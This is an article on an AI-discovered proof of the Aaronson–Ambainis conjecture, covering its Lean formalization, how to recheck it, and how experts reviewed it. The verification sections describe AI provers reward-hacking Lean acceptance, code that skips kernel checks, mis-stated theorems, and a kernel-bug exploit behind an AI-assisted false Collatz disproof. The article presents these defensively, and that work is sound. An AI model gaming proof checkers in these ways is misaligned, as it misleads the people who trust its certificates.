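PSI has not named the model. Aaronson describes it only as "an internal Claude model", which places it in Anthropic's main family of models. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026) that Anthropic did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

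The paper and the announcement also leave out the number of instances, the computing power and the cost. The only timing they give is "during the third day", for the exponent-22 version. The date of the run and the time the two improvements took are unknown. Aaronson heard about the result several weeks before the announcement, so the system had presumably found at least one complete proof by early or mid-October.

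The appendix also lists only statements that ended up in the paper. It mentions no earlier runs, abandoned approaches or errors that Lean exposed, so the three-day figure is weak evidence of how reliably the system could solve another problem of this kind.

It is also unclear how much the harness contributed compared with the model, and Aaronson writes that he doesn't know. Testing this would require giving the same model the same problem without the harness, and PSI reports no such experiment. People intervened at least once, when they directed the system to further open problems after the first proof.

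Turturean writes in his disclosure that the proof "has been formalized" but doesn't say who or what formalized it. He thanks Phiala Shanahan for comments on the formalization, which suggests that Shanahan reviewed it but not that Shanahan wrote it. 凤凰网, citing PSI's public description of the project, reports that AI models generated the formal proofs, the mathematical statements and the first draft of the paper. This second-hand summary is consistent with a run in which Lean checked three successive versions. It doesn't specify whether the model that found the proof also formalized it, how much people corrected, or how long the formalization took.

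## What Mathlib supplies and what had to be written

In his paper, Turturean gives the address of PSI's repository but not the Lean version, the Mathlib version or the size of the code. A Lean project normally records the Lean version in the file `lean-toolchain` and the exact revision of each library in `lake-manifest.json`. Mathlib changes daily and its contributors often rename theorems, so a proof that compiles with one revision may fail with the next.

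The code has to cover the paper's proof of the main theorem, which fills about 36 pages after three pages of definitions. Turturean lists only a few outside tools: linear algebra with polynomial entries, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Markov's inequality at an endpoint, a separation theorem for convex sets, and simple integrals of polynomials. Mathlib has general theory for all of these except perhaps Markov's inequality. The objects these tools act on are more specialized, and a formalizer will probably have to define most of them from scratch.

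| Step | General theory in Mathlib | Specific to this proof |
|---|---|---|
| Bijection theorem | Determinants, permutations, polynomials in several variables | Wings, agreement matrix, lowest monomials |
| Antipodal and all-pairs inequalities | Finite sums, functions glued from two others | Fractional certificates, boundary counts |
| Removing the weights | Cauchy–Schwarz inequality | Lemma on two families of vectors |
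| Certificate bound | Chebyshev polynomials, interpolation, separation of convex sets | Degree on the cube, block inequality, packings |
| Integration over levels | Integrals, lengths of intervals | Threshold functions, mean absolute increments |
| Averaging over light bits | Induction over finite sets | Influences, averages over a set of bits |

### The agreement matrix in Mathlib's terms

The bijection theorem uses a matrix $M$ that Turturean calls the agreement matrix, because each entry is a product over the bits on which two 1-inputs agree. The code below defines $M$ and states two lemmas about its determinant, with `Ones` and `flipSet` as before. It is an illustration, not an excerpt from PSI's repository, and may need small changes for a given Mathlib revision.

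```lean
def agree {n : ℕ} (x z : Fin n → Bool) : Finset (Fin n) :=
  Finset.univ.filter fun i => x i = z i

noncomputable def agreement {n : ℕ} (g : (Fin n → Bool) → Bool) :
    Matrix (Ones g) (Ones g) (MvPolynomial (Fin n) ℤ) :=
  Matrix.of fun x z => ∏ i ∈ agree x.1 z.1, MvPolynomial.X i

def IsLowest {n : ℕ} (m : Fin n →₀ ℕ)
    (q : MvPolynomial (Fin n) ℤ) : Prop :=
  m ∈ q.support ∧ ∀ m' ∈ q.support, ∑ i, m i ≤ ∑ i, m' i

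theorem det_agreement_ne_zero {n : ℕ}
    (g : (Fin n → Bool) → Bool) : (agreement g).det ≠ 0

theorem lowest_le {n : ℕ} (g : (Fin n → Bool) → Bool)
    (m : Fin n →₀ ℕ) (hm : IsLowest m (agreement g).det)
    (j : Fin n) :
    m j ≤ Fintype.card {x : Ones g // g (flipSet x.1 {j}) = false}
```

In Mathlib, any finite type can index the rows and columns of a matrix, so the 1-inputs can serve as indices without being numbered from 1 to $k$. The entries are polynomials with integer coefficients. A monomial is a list of exponents, one for each variable, and `q.support` is the set of monomials with nonzero coefficients in `q`. `IsLowest` picks out those with the smallest total degree. The two theorems still need proofs.

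For the first, Mathlib has Gershgorin's circle theorem, which locates the eigenvalues of a matrix, and the corollary that a matrix has a non-zero determinant if each diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Turturean proves this corollary in a few lines, but a formalizer can import it and then only has to substitute $2^n$ for every variable and compare the sizes of the entries. The alternative argument by Blanc and colleagues, that only the identity permutation keeps every bit, is shorter on paper. In Lean it would require isolating one coefficient in a sum over all permutations, so it may well be longer.

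The second theorem depends on the rule that multiplying a polynomial by a factor with constant term 1 doesn't change its lowest monomials. In Mathlib, the coefficient of a monomial $s^m$ in a product $uq$ is given as the sum of $u_aq_b$ over all pairs of exponent lists with $a + b = m$. When $s^m$ is a lowest monomial of $q$, the only nonzero term is the one with $a = 0$, which equals $q_m$. The proof is short, but the formalizer has to state and prove the rule for the notion of "lowest" defined above.

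Mathlib's determinant formula also differs slightly from Turturean's. He multiplies the entries in row $x$ and column $\tau(x)$, while Mathlib multiplies those in row $\sigma(z)$ and column $z$. Both formulas give the same determinant, but in the matrix $Q$, which takes the wings into account, the entry in row $x$ and column $z$ is 0 when $x$ and $z$ agree on a bit of the wing at $x$. Mathlib's $\sigma$ maps columns to rows, which is the wrong direction here, so the bijection theorem has to be applied to its inverse. Transposing $Q$ first would also work.

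### Sums over subsets

The proof often sums over all subsets of a set of bits. Mathlib has the general expansion

$$\prod_{i\in A}(\alpha_i+\beta_i) = \sum_{S\subseteq A}\;\prod_{i\in S}\alpha_i\prod_{i\in A\setminus S}\beta_i,$$

which covers the algebra in the step that combines the rows of $M$ along a wing. For a fixed column $z$, let $\varphi_i$ be $s_i$ where $x$ and $z$ agree and 1 where they differ, and let $\gamma_i$ be the factor after bit $i$ of $x$ flips, so that the two values change places. Taking $\alpha_i = -s_i\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i = \varphi_i$ turns the sum over subsets into a product.

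Converting between sets and inputs takes more of the work. The matrix product $PM$ sums over 1-inputs $w$, whereas the expansion sums over subsets $S$ of the wing. On paper, writing $w = x^S$ is enough to connect the two sums. A Lean proof has to give the map in one direction, show that every $x^S$ is a 1-input, and show that each 1-input in the sum comes from exactly one subset.

The step from antipodes to all pairs has a similar problem, and Turturean's solution suits Mathlib well. For a set $F$ of free bits, he forms the string $\gamma_F(z,u)$, which takes the bits in $F$ from $u$ and the others from $z$. Mathlib calls this construction `Finset.piecewise`. To count how often each string arises, Turturean considers the map

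$$(z,u) \mapsto (\gamma_F(z,u),\,\gamma_F(u,z)).$$

The map on pairs $(z,u)$ exchanges the bits of $z$ and $u$ that lie in $F$, so applying it twice restores the original pair. It is therefore a bijection, and Mathlib can use it to reorder a finite sum. Since $\gamma_F(z,u)$ is the first member of the new pair and the second can be any of $2^n$ strings, each string equals $\gamma_F(z,u)$ for exactly $2^n$ pairs $(z,u)$.

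### Cauchy–Schwarz without square roots

When Turturean removes the weights, he splits a product into two factors that contain $\sqrt{s_{xy}}$ and $1/\sqrt{s_{xy}}$. One of Mathlib's versions of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes the square roots unnecessary. If $f_i$ and $g_i$ are non-negative and $r_i^2 = f_ig_i$ for every $i$, then

$$\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_i f_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big).$$

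For the sum over pairs, $r$ is $v(x)v(y)$, $f$ is $v(x)^2v(y)^2s_{xy}$ and $g$ is $1/s_{xy}$. The condition $r^2 = fg$ holds because $s_{xy}$ is positive.

Turturean's choice of weights brings a square root back, since it uses $\sqrt{X_jY_j}$. With the weights of Blanc and colleagues, $w_j = 1/(X_j+\varepsilon)$, none remains, and the argument gives

$$(V_1V_0)^2 \le C\,V_0\,(V_1+n\varepsilon) \qquad\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

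Letting $\varepsilon$ tend to 0 requires no theory of limits in Lean. The rules for inequalities are enough to show that if a number is at most $b + c\varepsilon$ for every positive $\varepsilon$, it is at most $b$. A formalizer could adopt these weights and leave the rest of Turturean's proof unchanged.

### Degree and the Fourier expansion

Mathlib covers Fourier analysis on finite commutative groups, using complex-valued functions called characters. The products $\chi_T$ of signs are the characters of the group of bit strings. A formalizer who used the general theory would still have to match characters with sets of positions, convert from complex to real numbers, and define degree by the sizes of the sets.

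Starting from scratch may be easier. For two strings of signs $x$ and $z$, the product of all the factors $(1+x_iz_i)/2$ is 1 if the strings are equal and 0 otherwise. Expanding it with the rule for subsets gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{1+x_iz_i}{2} = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_T\chi_T(x)\chi_T(z).$$

Multiplying by $f(z)$ and summing over all $z$ gives the Fourier expansion of $f$. Turturean obtains the expansion by counting dimensions instead, but later in the paper he uses the same product to show that the extension of $f$ to the solid cube is an average of values of $f$. With $x$ replaced by a point $u$ of the solid cube, the products are the weights of that average, so one identity can support both steps.

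The certificate bound also needs the product of functions of degree $d$ and $e$ to have degree at most $d+e$. This is awkward to prove if the definition of degree requires certain Fourier coefficients to be 0. It is easier if the definition requires $f$ to be a linear combination of products $\chi_T$ with at most $d$ factors, because multiplying two such products cancels any shared signs and leaves at most $d+e$ factors. A project can use both definitions if it proves once that they are equivalent.

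Corollary 1.2 needs one more conversion because it starts from an ordinary polynomial. After changing bits to signs, the formalizer has to match each product of powers $x_i^{k_i}$ with $\chi_T$, where $T$ is the set of indices $i$ for which $k_i$ is odd.

### Chebyshev polynomials and Markov's inequality

Mathlib defines the Chebyshev polynomials and contains the identities $T_k(\cos\theta) = \cos(k\theta)$ and $T_k' = kU_{k-1}$, where $U_{k-1}$ is a Chebyshev polynomial of the second kind. Since $U_{k-1}(1) = k$, the slope of $T_k$ at 1 is $k^2$. Turturean derives the slope directly from the recurrence, and either derivation is easy to formalize.

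Markov's inequality is the least certain item. The endpoint version may need a new proof, depending on whether the Mathlib revision already includes it among its results on extremal properties of Chebyshev polynomials. If it doesn't, the formalizer can follow Turturean's proof, which takes about a page. Mathlib supplies the interpolation polynomials $\psi_k$, each equal to 1 at one of the points $\cos(k\pi/D)$ and 0 at the others. The work is to show that the slopes $\psi_k'(1)$ alternate in sign. For $k \ge 1$, the denominator of $\psi_k'(1)$ is a product of differences, exactly $k of which are negative. A person can see this from the order of the points, but a Lean proof has to split the product at $k$ and treat the two parts separately.

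A polynomial in Mathlib is a formal object with coefficients, distinct from the function it defines. The sensitivity lemma sets some variables of the extended function to $1-s$, which at first gives only a function of $s$. Before using Markov's inequality, the formalizer must also write down a polynomial with these values and bound its degree.

The step from fractional packings to certificates can be shorter than in the paper. Turturean proves the separation lemma by finding the point of a compact set nearest to the orthant. Mathlib has a form of the Hahn–Banach theorem for a compact convex set $C$ and a closed convex set that doesn't meet it. With the non-negative orthant as the second set, the theorem gives a linear function $\ell$ and a number $b$ such that $\ell < b$ on $C$ and $\ell > b$ on the orthant. The orthant contains 0, so $b$ is negative, and $\ell$ is negative on all of $C$.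 The coefficients of $\ell$ are non-negative, because if one were negative, increasing the corresponding coordinate of a point in the orthant would eventually bring $\ell$ below $b$. These coefficients are the numbers $\kappa_S$ used in the duality argument.

Mathlib also supplies two smaller estimates. The approximation of packings by lists of blocks uses $1-\cos\theta \le \theta^2/2$, which is in Mathlib as a lower bound for the cosine. The final arithmetic uses $\pi^2 < 10$, which follows from Mathlib's bound $\pi < 3.15$.

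### Averages and integrals

Mathlib defines variance within a general theory of probability on measure spaces. A project could use this definition by putting the uniform measure on the cube. The extra conditions would be easy to prove, since everything on a finite space is measurable, but the project would have to prove them repeatedly. Writing the variance as a finite sum divided by $2^n$ avoids this and is easier for an outsider to check. Little is lost, because the proof uses hardly any probability theory beyond rearranging sums.

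The same is true of averaging over the light bits. Mathlib's general notion for this is conditional expectation, but Turturean needs only the function $(f(x)+f(x^j))/2$, applied to one bit after another. That the variance falls by exactly the influence follows from

$$(p+q)^2 + (p-q)^2 = 2p^2 + 2q^2,$$

which Lean's `ring` tactic proves automatically. His induction adds one bit at a time to a finite set, and Mathlib's standard induction principle for finite sets has the same form.

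Measure theory is hard to avoid only in the integration over levels, which needs very little of it. One integral is of $u(\Delta-u)$ from 0 to $\Delta$, and the other is the length of an interval. Both sides of the inequality are 0 for levels outside the range of $f$, so a formalizer can integrate from the smallest value of $f$ to the largest.

### Why an elementary proof helps

Turturean's proof uses neither decision trees nor the hypercontractive inequality, a standard tool for Boolean functions that bounds the higher moments of a low-degree polynomial by its variance. The proof by Huffstutler and colleagues relies on the older decision-tree theorem, so formalizing their proof would require first defining decision trees and proving that theorem, unless a library already had it.

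The proof is "elementary" in that it needs few outside theorems, but it still has a long chain of definitions. Most of these, including wings, fractional certificates, packings and the agreement matrix, occur only inside the proof and can't affect the meaning of the result. If a formalizer defined a wing incorrectly, some later step would probably fail. If every step still went through, the final theorem would still be true, because its statement doesn't mention wings. The statement does depend on the definitions of degree, variance and influence.

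This limits what a reader has to inspect by hand. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-generated Lean code should be tested before anyone relies on it. For this theorem, the definitions a person needs to check fit on about a page, however long the rest of the code is.

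## What the kernel check establishes and how to repeat it

When Lean's kernel accepts a theorem, the stated proposition follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the statement. The kernel does not check whether names and comments describe the theorem accurately, so it would accept a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 under the name `aaronson_ambainis`. Lean's reference manual therefore distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

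The manual also distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the reader or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. A proof can be malicious in this sense without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its file also rewards any trick that gets a file accepted without proving the theorem.

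### The three standard axioms

Lean lists the axioms behind a theorem on request. For the earlier illustration of the exponent-7 bound, the command would be

```lean
#print axioms influential_variable
```

For a finished theorem about real numbers, the answer is normally `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are Lean's standard axioms.

The first, `propext`, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. A proof can then replace one with the other inside a larger expression.

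`Quot.sound` is for objects that mathematicians build by treating different things as the same. For example, Mathlib constructs the real numbers from sequences of rational numbers, and two sequences represent the same number if their difference tends to 0. `Quot.sound` turns the equivalence of two such sequences into an equality of real numbers. Lean also uses it to prove that two functions are equal if they agree on every input.

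`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element, without specifying which. Turturean's argument proves only that a certificate exists at every input and then picks one, which Lean proofs usually do with this axiom. Together, the three axioms imply that every proposition is true or false. Most mathematicians take both the axioms and this consequence for granted.

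### Unfinished proofs and extra axioms

A Lean user who wants to postpone a proof writes `sorry` in its place. Lean accepts the theorem with a warning, and later theorems can use it:

```lean
theorem hard_lemma (n : Nat) : n < n := by
  sorry

theorem main_result : 5 < 5 := hard_lemma 5

#print axioms main_result
```

Lean warns about `hard_lemma` but not about `main_result`, which falsely states that 5 is less than 5. In a large project, the warning may be hundreds of files away from the main theorem. According to the manual, the editor shows its blue double check marks even next to a theorem that depends on an unfinished one. The last line of the example reveals the missing proof, because its output contains `sorryAx`, the axiom that Lean substitutes for it.

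An `axiom` declaration leaves the same kind of gap without any warning, so only the list of axioms would show that a project had assumed the certificate bound instead of proving it. If the list includes `Lean.trustCompiler`, Lean ran a calculation in the proof as compiled code and accepted the result without proof, so Lean's compiler has to be correct too. External checkers can't verify such a proof.

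All this assumes that Lean has compiled the file containing the main theorem. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for anyone who claims a Lean proof, tells authors to make sure that the project's root file imports it. Otherwise `lake build`, the command that compiles a project, can succeed without compiling that file.

### Statements with the wrong meaning

The list of axioms doesn't show whether a theorem states the intended claim. Xena gives a two-line definition named `FermatsLastTheorem` that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Someone would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement, but mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous.

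Such a mistake is easy to make with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The polynomial has to stay between 0 and 1 on bit strings, but a formalizer might impose the condition at all real points:

```lean
(hbdd : ∀ X : Fin n → ℝ,
    0 ≤ MvPolynomial.eval X p ∧ MvPolynomial.eval X p ≤ 1)
```

If the formal theorem required the polynomial to be bounded on all of $\mathbb{R}^n$, the polynomial would have to be constant, so its variance would be 0. The theorem also assumes positive variance, so no polynomial would satisfy its hypotheses. Lean would then accept a short proof by contradiction that uses only the standard axioms.

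A reader can detect this by proving in Lean that some non-trivial example satisfies all the hypotheses. PSI's four-bit polynomial, $0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$, satisfies the correct hypotheses but not the altered one, because its value is 5.1 when $x_4 = 10$ and the other variables are 0.

The same polynomial can test the definition of influence. Bit 4 should have influence $1/4$. The result would be $1$ if the definition divided by $n$ instead of $2^n$ when averaging, $1/2$ if it used absolute changes instead of squared ones, and $1/16$ if it had a stray factor of one half inside the square. A short Lean proof that the influence is $1/4$ rules out all three errors.

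A project can also prove a theorem other than the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could have assumed that it did.

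Someone who can read Lean has to compare the formal statement with the paper, and the amount of work varies widely. In Axiom Math's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions run to about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The earlier illustration of the Aaronson–Ambainis statement takes about twenty lines on top of Mathlib, including all its definitions.

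### Code that interferes with the check

Lean runs a project's tactics and other programs while it compiles the files. These programs can do anything the user's account allows, including deleting files. They can also add a theorem to Lean's records without having the kernel check the proof. One setting, `debug.skipKernelTC`, turns this check off. A theorem added without the check looks like any other, and `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual.

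The tool `lean4checker` catches theorems that have bypassed the kernel. It reads the compiled files and rechecks the proofs in them with the kernel. With the option `--fresh`, it also rechecks the imported libraries. But it does not check the format of the compiled files, which a determined attacker could corrupt. It also runs only after the build, when hostile code may already have tampered with the computer.

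For this reason, Xena's author tried to compile Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. The 13 million lines of code soon exhausted the machine's memory, and the build succeeded only after Anthropic lent a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Comparator and SafeVerify

The manual's gold standard is Comparator, a program that checks a proof against a statement the reader trusts. The reader writes a file, `Challenge.lean`, that contains the definitions and the theorem, with `sorry` for the proof. The other side supplies `Solution.lean`, with the same theorem and an actual proof. As Reservoir's *Comparator* page explains, the program then

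1. builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results to a simpler format,
2. checks that every definition behind the challenge's statement is the same in the solution,
3. checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and
4. replays the solution's proofs in Lean's kernel.

Step 2 also detects misleading notation. Lean lets a project redefine symbols such as `+`, so two statements can look the same but mean different things. Comparator compares the underlying definitions instead of the text.

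A challenge can leave a definition open for the solution to fill in, which suits the original form of the conjecture. The challenge could declare a natural number `exponent` without giving its value and use it in the bound. The solution would then define it as 7. Since the number is fixed before the theorem introduces any polynomial, it can't depend on one. According to Reservoir, people can game many such challenges. For example, if the challenge is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a solution can define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the two equivalent. That trick doesn't work for the exponent, because any natural number for which the theorem holds is a legitimate answer.

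SafeVerify does a similar comparison on compiled files. These files depend on the version of Lean that produced them, so SafeVerify's developers keep older versions of the tool for particular sets of proofs. Reservoir lists SafeVerify branches for AI provers including DeepSeek Prover V2 and Kimina-Prover. In *Updates*, the developer gasstationmanager recommends that anyone who formalizes mathematics with AI keep the theorem statements in a separate directory and run both tools against them. The developer has also set up a registry where human experts can sign off on the statements.

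### Bugs in the kernel

Replaying a proof in the same kernel doesn't protect against a soundness bug in that kernel, which would let it accept a proof of something false. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It works only if hostile code runs in the same process as the kernel, and such code can already cheat in simpler ways. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, it doesn't affect Comparator.

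The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd $n$ with $3n+1$. The file contained no `sorry`, but its proof was invalid and relied on the kernel's failure to check some of the parameters in an unusual kind of type definition. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a small proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 confirm that the exploit also worked through Comparator.

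Independent kernels are meant to catch this kind of bug. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a Lean checker written in Lean, argues that ordinary tests rarely find soundness bugs because these bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. Someone who writes a second kernel from scratch is less likely to overlook the same case. The kernel nanoda, which the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* page describes as an independent implementation in Rust, did not have the July bug.

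Comparator can now run both nanoda and the official kernel, so a false proof has to get past both. This makes an accident much less likely but doesn't rule out an attack. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit the July bug and an unrelated nanoda bug. Both bugs have since been fixed, and Lean's developers recommend the latest version to anyone guarding against malicious proofs.

PSI's proof is unlikely to use the July bug by accident, because it is about finite sums, matrices and polynomials and has no obvious need for exotic type definitions. Lean 4.32.2 and later versions contain the fix, so the version number in the project's `lean-toolchain` file shows whether PSI's build included it.

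### Rechecking PSI's proof

PSI's public repository contains the paper and the formalization. The basic test, which assumes an honest project, is to build the formalization, find the formal versions of Theorem 1.1 and Corollary 1.2, print the axioms they depend on, and read their statements. Since AI models produced the mathematics and reportedly the formal proofs, it makes sense to go further and run Comparator.

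The challenge file could consist of the earlier illustration with `import Mathlib` at the top and `:= by sorry` at the end. It should use the same Lean version and Mathlib revision as PSI's project. The configuration would be:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["influential_variable"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
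  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

PSI's code probably uses other names and may define the same quantities differently, in which case Comparator would reject it as it stands. The reader would then need a solution file that imports PSI's theorem, repeats the challenge's definitions and derives `influential_variable` from PSI's theorem. For example, if PSI represents a bit string by the set of positions of its ones, the solution would have to show that the variance and the influences are the same under both representations. This should take far less work than proving the theorem.

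Such a derivation also leaves less code for a person to read, because only the challenge file needs a careful reading once Comparator accepts the solution. If PSI's definition of influence were wrong in a way that weakened the theorem, the derivation would fail, because the weaker theorem would not imply the correct one. In a December 2025 discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) urged the community to think seriously about how it specifies target theorems, and participants favoured challenge files that import only Mathlib.

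For Corollary 1.2, the reader has to check the following points in that file:

- The polynomial has real coefficients, and the bounds 0 and 1 apply to all bit strings and only to them.
- The mean divides by $2^n$, and the variance and influence use squares.
- The influence compares each string with the one that differs in exactly the given bit.
- The degree bound applies to the same polynomial, and the exponent is the number 7.

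Theorem 1.1 needs a second challenge that uses signs instead of bits, includes the factor of one half in the influence, and defines the degree by Fourier coefficients. A reader who cares only about the original conjecture can skip this challenge.

Comparator's guarantee assumes that nobody has previously compiled the untrusted code on the same system, since that code could have altered the challenge file. Anyone who writes the solution by trial and error should therefore do so on one machine and run the final check on a clean one. Comparator also trusts the project's build configuration, so that should be reviewed too. The sandbox program, landrun, requires Linux.

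Even after a successful run, the result depends on three assumptions. Lean's logic is consistent, at least one of the two kernels checks this proof correctly, and Comparator and its sandbox work. None of these is specific to PSI's theorem. An error that matters is most likely to be in the challenge file, which is also the easiest part to inspect.

### Who has looked at the formalization

Turturean thanks Jim Halverson for auditing the proof and Phiala Shanahan for commenting on the formalization. The acknowledgement doesn't specify what Shanahan's comments were, or whether Halverson audited the written proof, the Lean code or both. Halverson co-led the effort, so his audit was internal. The four complexity theorists who wrote the exposition worked from the written proof.

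Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he gave the existence of a Lean certificate as one of two reasons for believing the result. The post doesn't mention anyone outside PSI rerunning the check.

凤凰网 reported on 8 November that State of Proof, a website that tracks research claims, considered PSI's published record of the Lean check useful material for a review, but had not reproduced the check itself or confirmed that the work had passed peer review at a journal. The report came two days after the announcement, so the lack of a reproduction is little evidence of how hard the check is to repeat.

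Nobody appears to have published an independent rebuild since then. The claim that the kernel accepted the proof therefore still depends on PSI's own statement, although anyone with the repository and a suitable computer can test it. A report of a rebuild would have to give the exact code revision, the Lean and Mathlib versions, the challenge file and the list of axioms so that others could repeat it.

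## Expert reading, the announcement and peer review

PSI announced the proof before any journal had reviewed it. Lean's kernel had already checked every step, but PSI didn't publish as soon as Lean had accepted the proof. Specialists were reading it before 6 November.

### From the first readers to the announcement

PSI told Scott Aaronson about the proof several weeks before the announcement, and he had to keep it secret until then. He put the company in touch with Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who were well prepared to find a mistake because in August they had proved the quantum statement for algorithms with a fixed number of parallel rounds. PSI suggested that they write an exposition, and they state in a note at the front of it that neither PSI nor Anthropic paid them.

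By 6 November the four had sent PSI their comments, and PSI's announcement quotes their verdict: "Everything is brought together in a rather magical way." Its wording suggests that they were still reading. Two days later Aaronson wrote that they had understood the proof, and he linked to their exposition.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Blanc and colleagues post their proof for parallel rounds |
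| Several weeks before 6 November | PSI tells Aaronson, who refers the company to the four |
| 6 November | PSI publishes the announcement, the paper and the Lean code |
| 8 November | Aaronson writes about the proof and links to the exposition |
| 10 November | Date on the exposition's arXiv version and on the short proof by Huffstutler and colleagues |

Turturean's paper also went onto the preprint server arXiv in November.

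Researchers in this field routinely announce results before journal review, so PSI didn't need a Lean certificate to do the same. Aaronson and Ambainis posted the paper containing their conjecture in November 2009, nearly five years before a journal published it. PSI also had a Lean-checked proof soon after the third day of its run, and presumably had not yet made it public when it told Aaronson. If the certificate alone had been enough, the company could have published then.

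The certificate probably had more effect on how readily other people believed the announcement. A startup was presenting an AI model's solution to a well-known problem, and most readers could not quickly judge 60 pages of mathematics.

### Aaronson's two reasons

On 8 November Aaronson had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it was correct. He cited its Lean certificate and the human experts who had already gone over the proof and understood it. He added that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

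These reasons complement each other because they guard against different mistakes. A tired reader can accept a faulty step that the kernel would reject. The kernel can't detect that a formal statement means something other than its author intended, whereas people who have worked on a conjecture soon notice if a paper proves something else. But the four experts read the written proof, so their reading doesn't confirm that the Lean code states the conjecture correctly.

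Aaronson had expected the conjecture to be true all along, so he also needed less persuading than a neutral reader. He was satisfied to be right and awestruck by what AI could now do, but disappointed that people hadn't proved it first. He thinks they very likely would have, given some more years. He was also tired, because solutions to old problems were arriving faster than anyone could digest them. He had been surprised that this conjecture was missing from the large collection of results OpenAI released in October.

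### The proof that failed in 2019

Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had posted an earlier proof of the conjecture on 9 November 2019. It was 19 pages long and had not been formally checked. Aaronson congratulated them on his blog before he had studied the paper, in a post whose title dated the conjecture "(2008-2019)". On 20 November he worked through the whole paper, taking some standard facts on faith, and called it "great".

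He summarizes the argument roughly as follows. The proof first fixes a random selection of the variables, which weakens the high-degree terms. It then searches the remaining variables for a small coalition, meaning a set of variables that can substantially bias the function when set the right way, and repeats the search on fewer and fewer variables. Each coalition lowers a measure of how sensitive the function is to flipping blocks of bits, and this measure can drop only $O(d^2)$ times before the function is nearly constant. This gives a classical algorithm whose number of queries depends on $d$, the permitted error and $\log n$. The factor $\log n$ then disappears because a bounded polynomial of degree $d$ essentially depends on at most $2^{O(d)}$ variables. For a quantum algorithm with $T$ queries, this would have given a classical algorithm with $O(T^{18})$ queries.

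The mathematician Paata Ivanishvili found the flaw. In their withdrawal notice of 2 December 2019, Keller and Klein wrote that Lemma 5.3 "does not prove the assertion it claims to prove" and that the whole argument fails without it. The false proof had been public for just over three weeks. Ivanishvili kept working in the area and in 2026 contributed to the proof of one of the special cases settled before the full conjecture.

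Lean is very good at catching this kind of error. Someone formalizing the 2019 paper could not have got past Lemma 5.3 without explicitly leaving a step unproved. But in 2019 hardly anyone formalized a new research paper before posting it.

The episode also shows how much expert readings can vary in thoroughness. Aaronson read the paper in an evening and called his own understanding imperfect, while Ivanishvili read it closely enough to show that its proof failed. In 2026, Blanc and colleagues took more time than Aaronson had in 2019, and then wrote out a complete proof in their own words, which is a much harder test than following someone else's. They could still have missed something, so a reader who remembers 2019 has good reason to want the Lean certificate as well.

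### What the readers and the kernel each covered

The experts and Lean confirmed slightly different theorems. Blanc and colleagues simplified the argument but got weaker exponents, so their text supports the conjecture itself but not Turturean's exponent 7. Support for that exponent comes only from Turturean's paper, the Lean formalization and, if it covered these steps, Jim Halverson's audit at PSI.

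The formal check does not cover the step from polynomials to quantum computers, which went through journal review years ago. The public claim that quantum speedups need structure therefore depends on both that older theorem and the new one, which Lean and the experts checked.

A third group, Thomas Huffstutler, David Miloschewsky and Supartha Podder of Stony Brook University, dated their short proof 10 November, four days after the announcement. Apart from the special case of the two-sided inequality, the proof uses only their own earlier work and published theorems. If a promise holds for a fraction $\delta$ of all inputs and a quantum algorithm solves the problem with $Q$ queries, their classical algorithm needs $O(Q^6/(\varepsilon\delta)^2)$ queries and is right on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs that satisfy the promise.

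They could move so fast because they had spent the previous four months on this route, with help from ChatGPT, and lacked only one ingredient, which Turturean's inequality supplied. They recognized it as the missing piece, where readers without that background would have seen one certified line among many in a Lean file. They extracted the inequality, reproved a version of it and built a different proof around it. This is strong evidence that the written argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on PSI's code.

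Blanc and colleagues disclose that they used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof and write the exposition.

### The state of peer review

On 8 November, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reported that no peer-reviewed journal had published the work and that independent review was continuing. Turturean names no journal in the paper. It is unclear whether he has submitted it to one since, and there is no confirmed report of a referee's verdict or an acceptance. The exposition won't provide a peer-reviewed account either, because its authors don't intend to publish it in a journal or at a conference.

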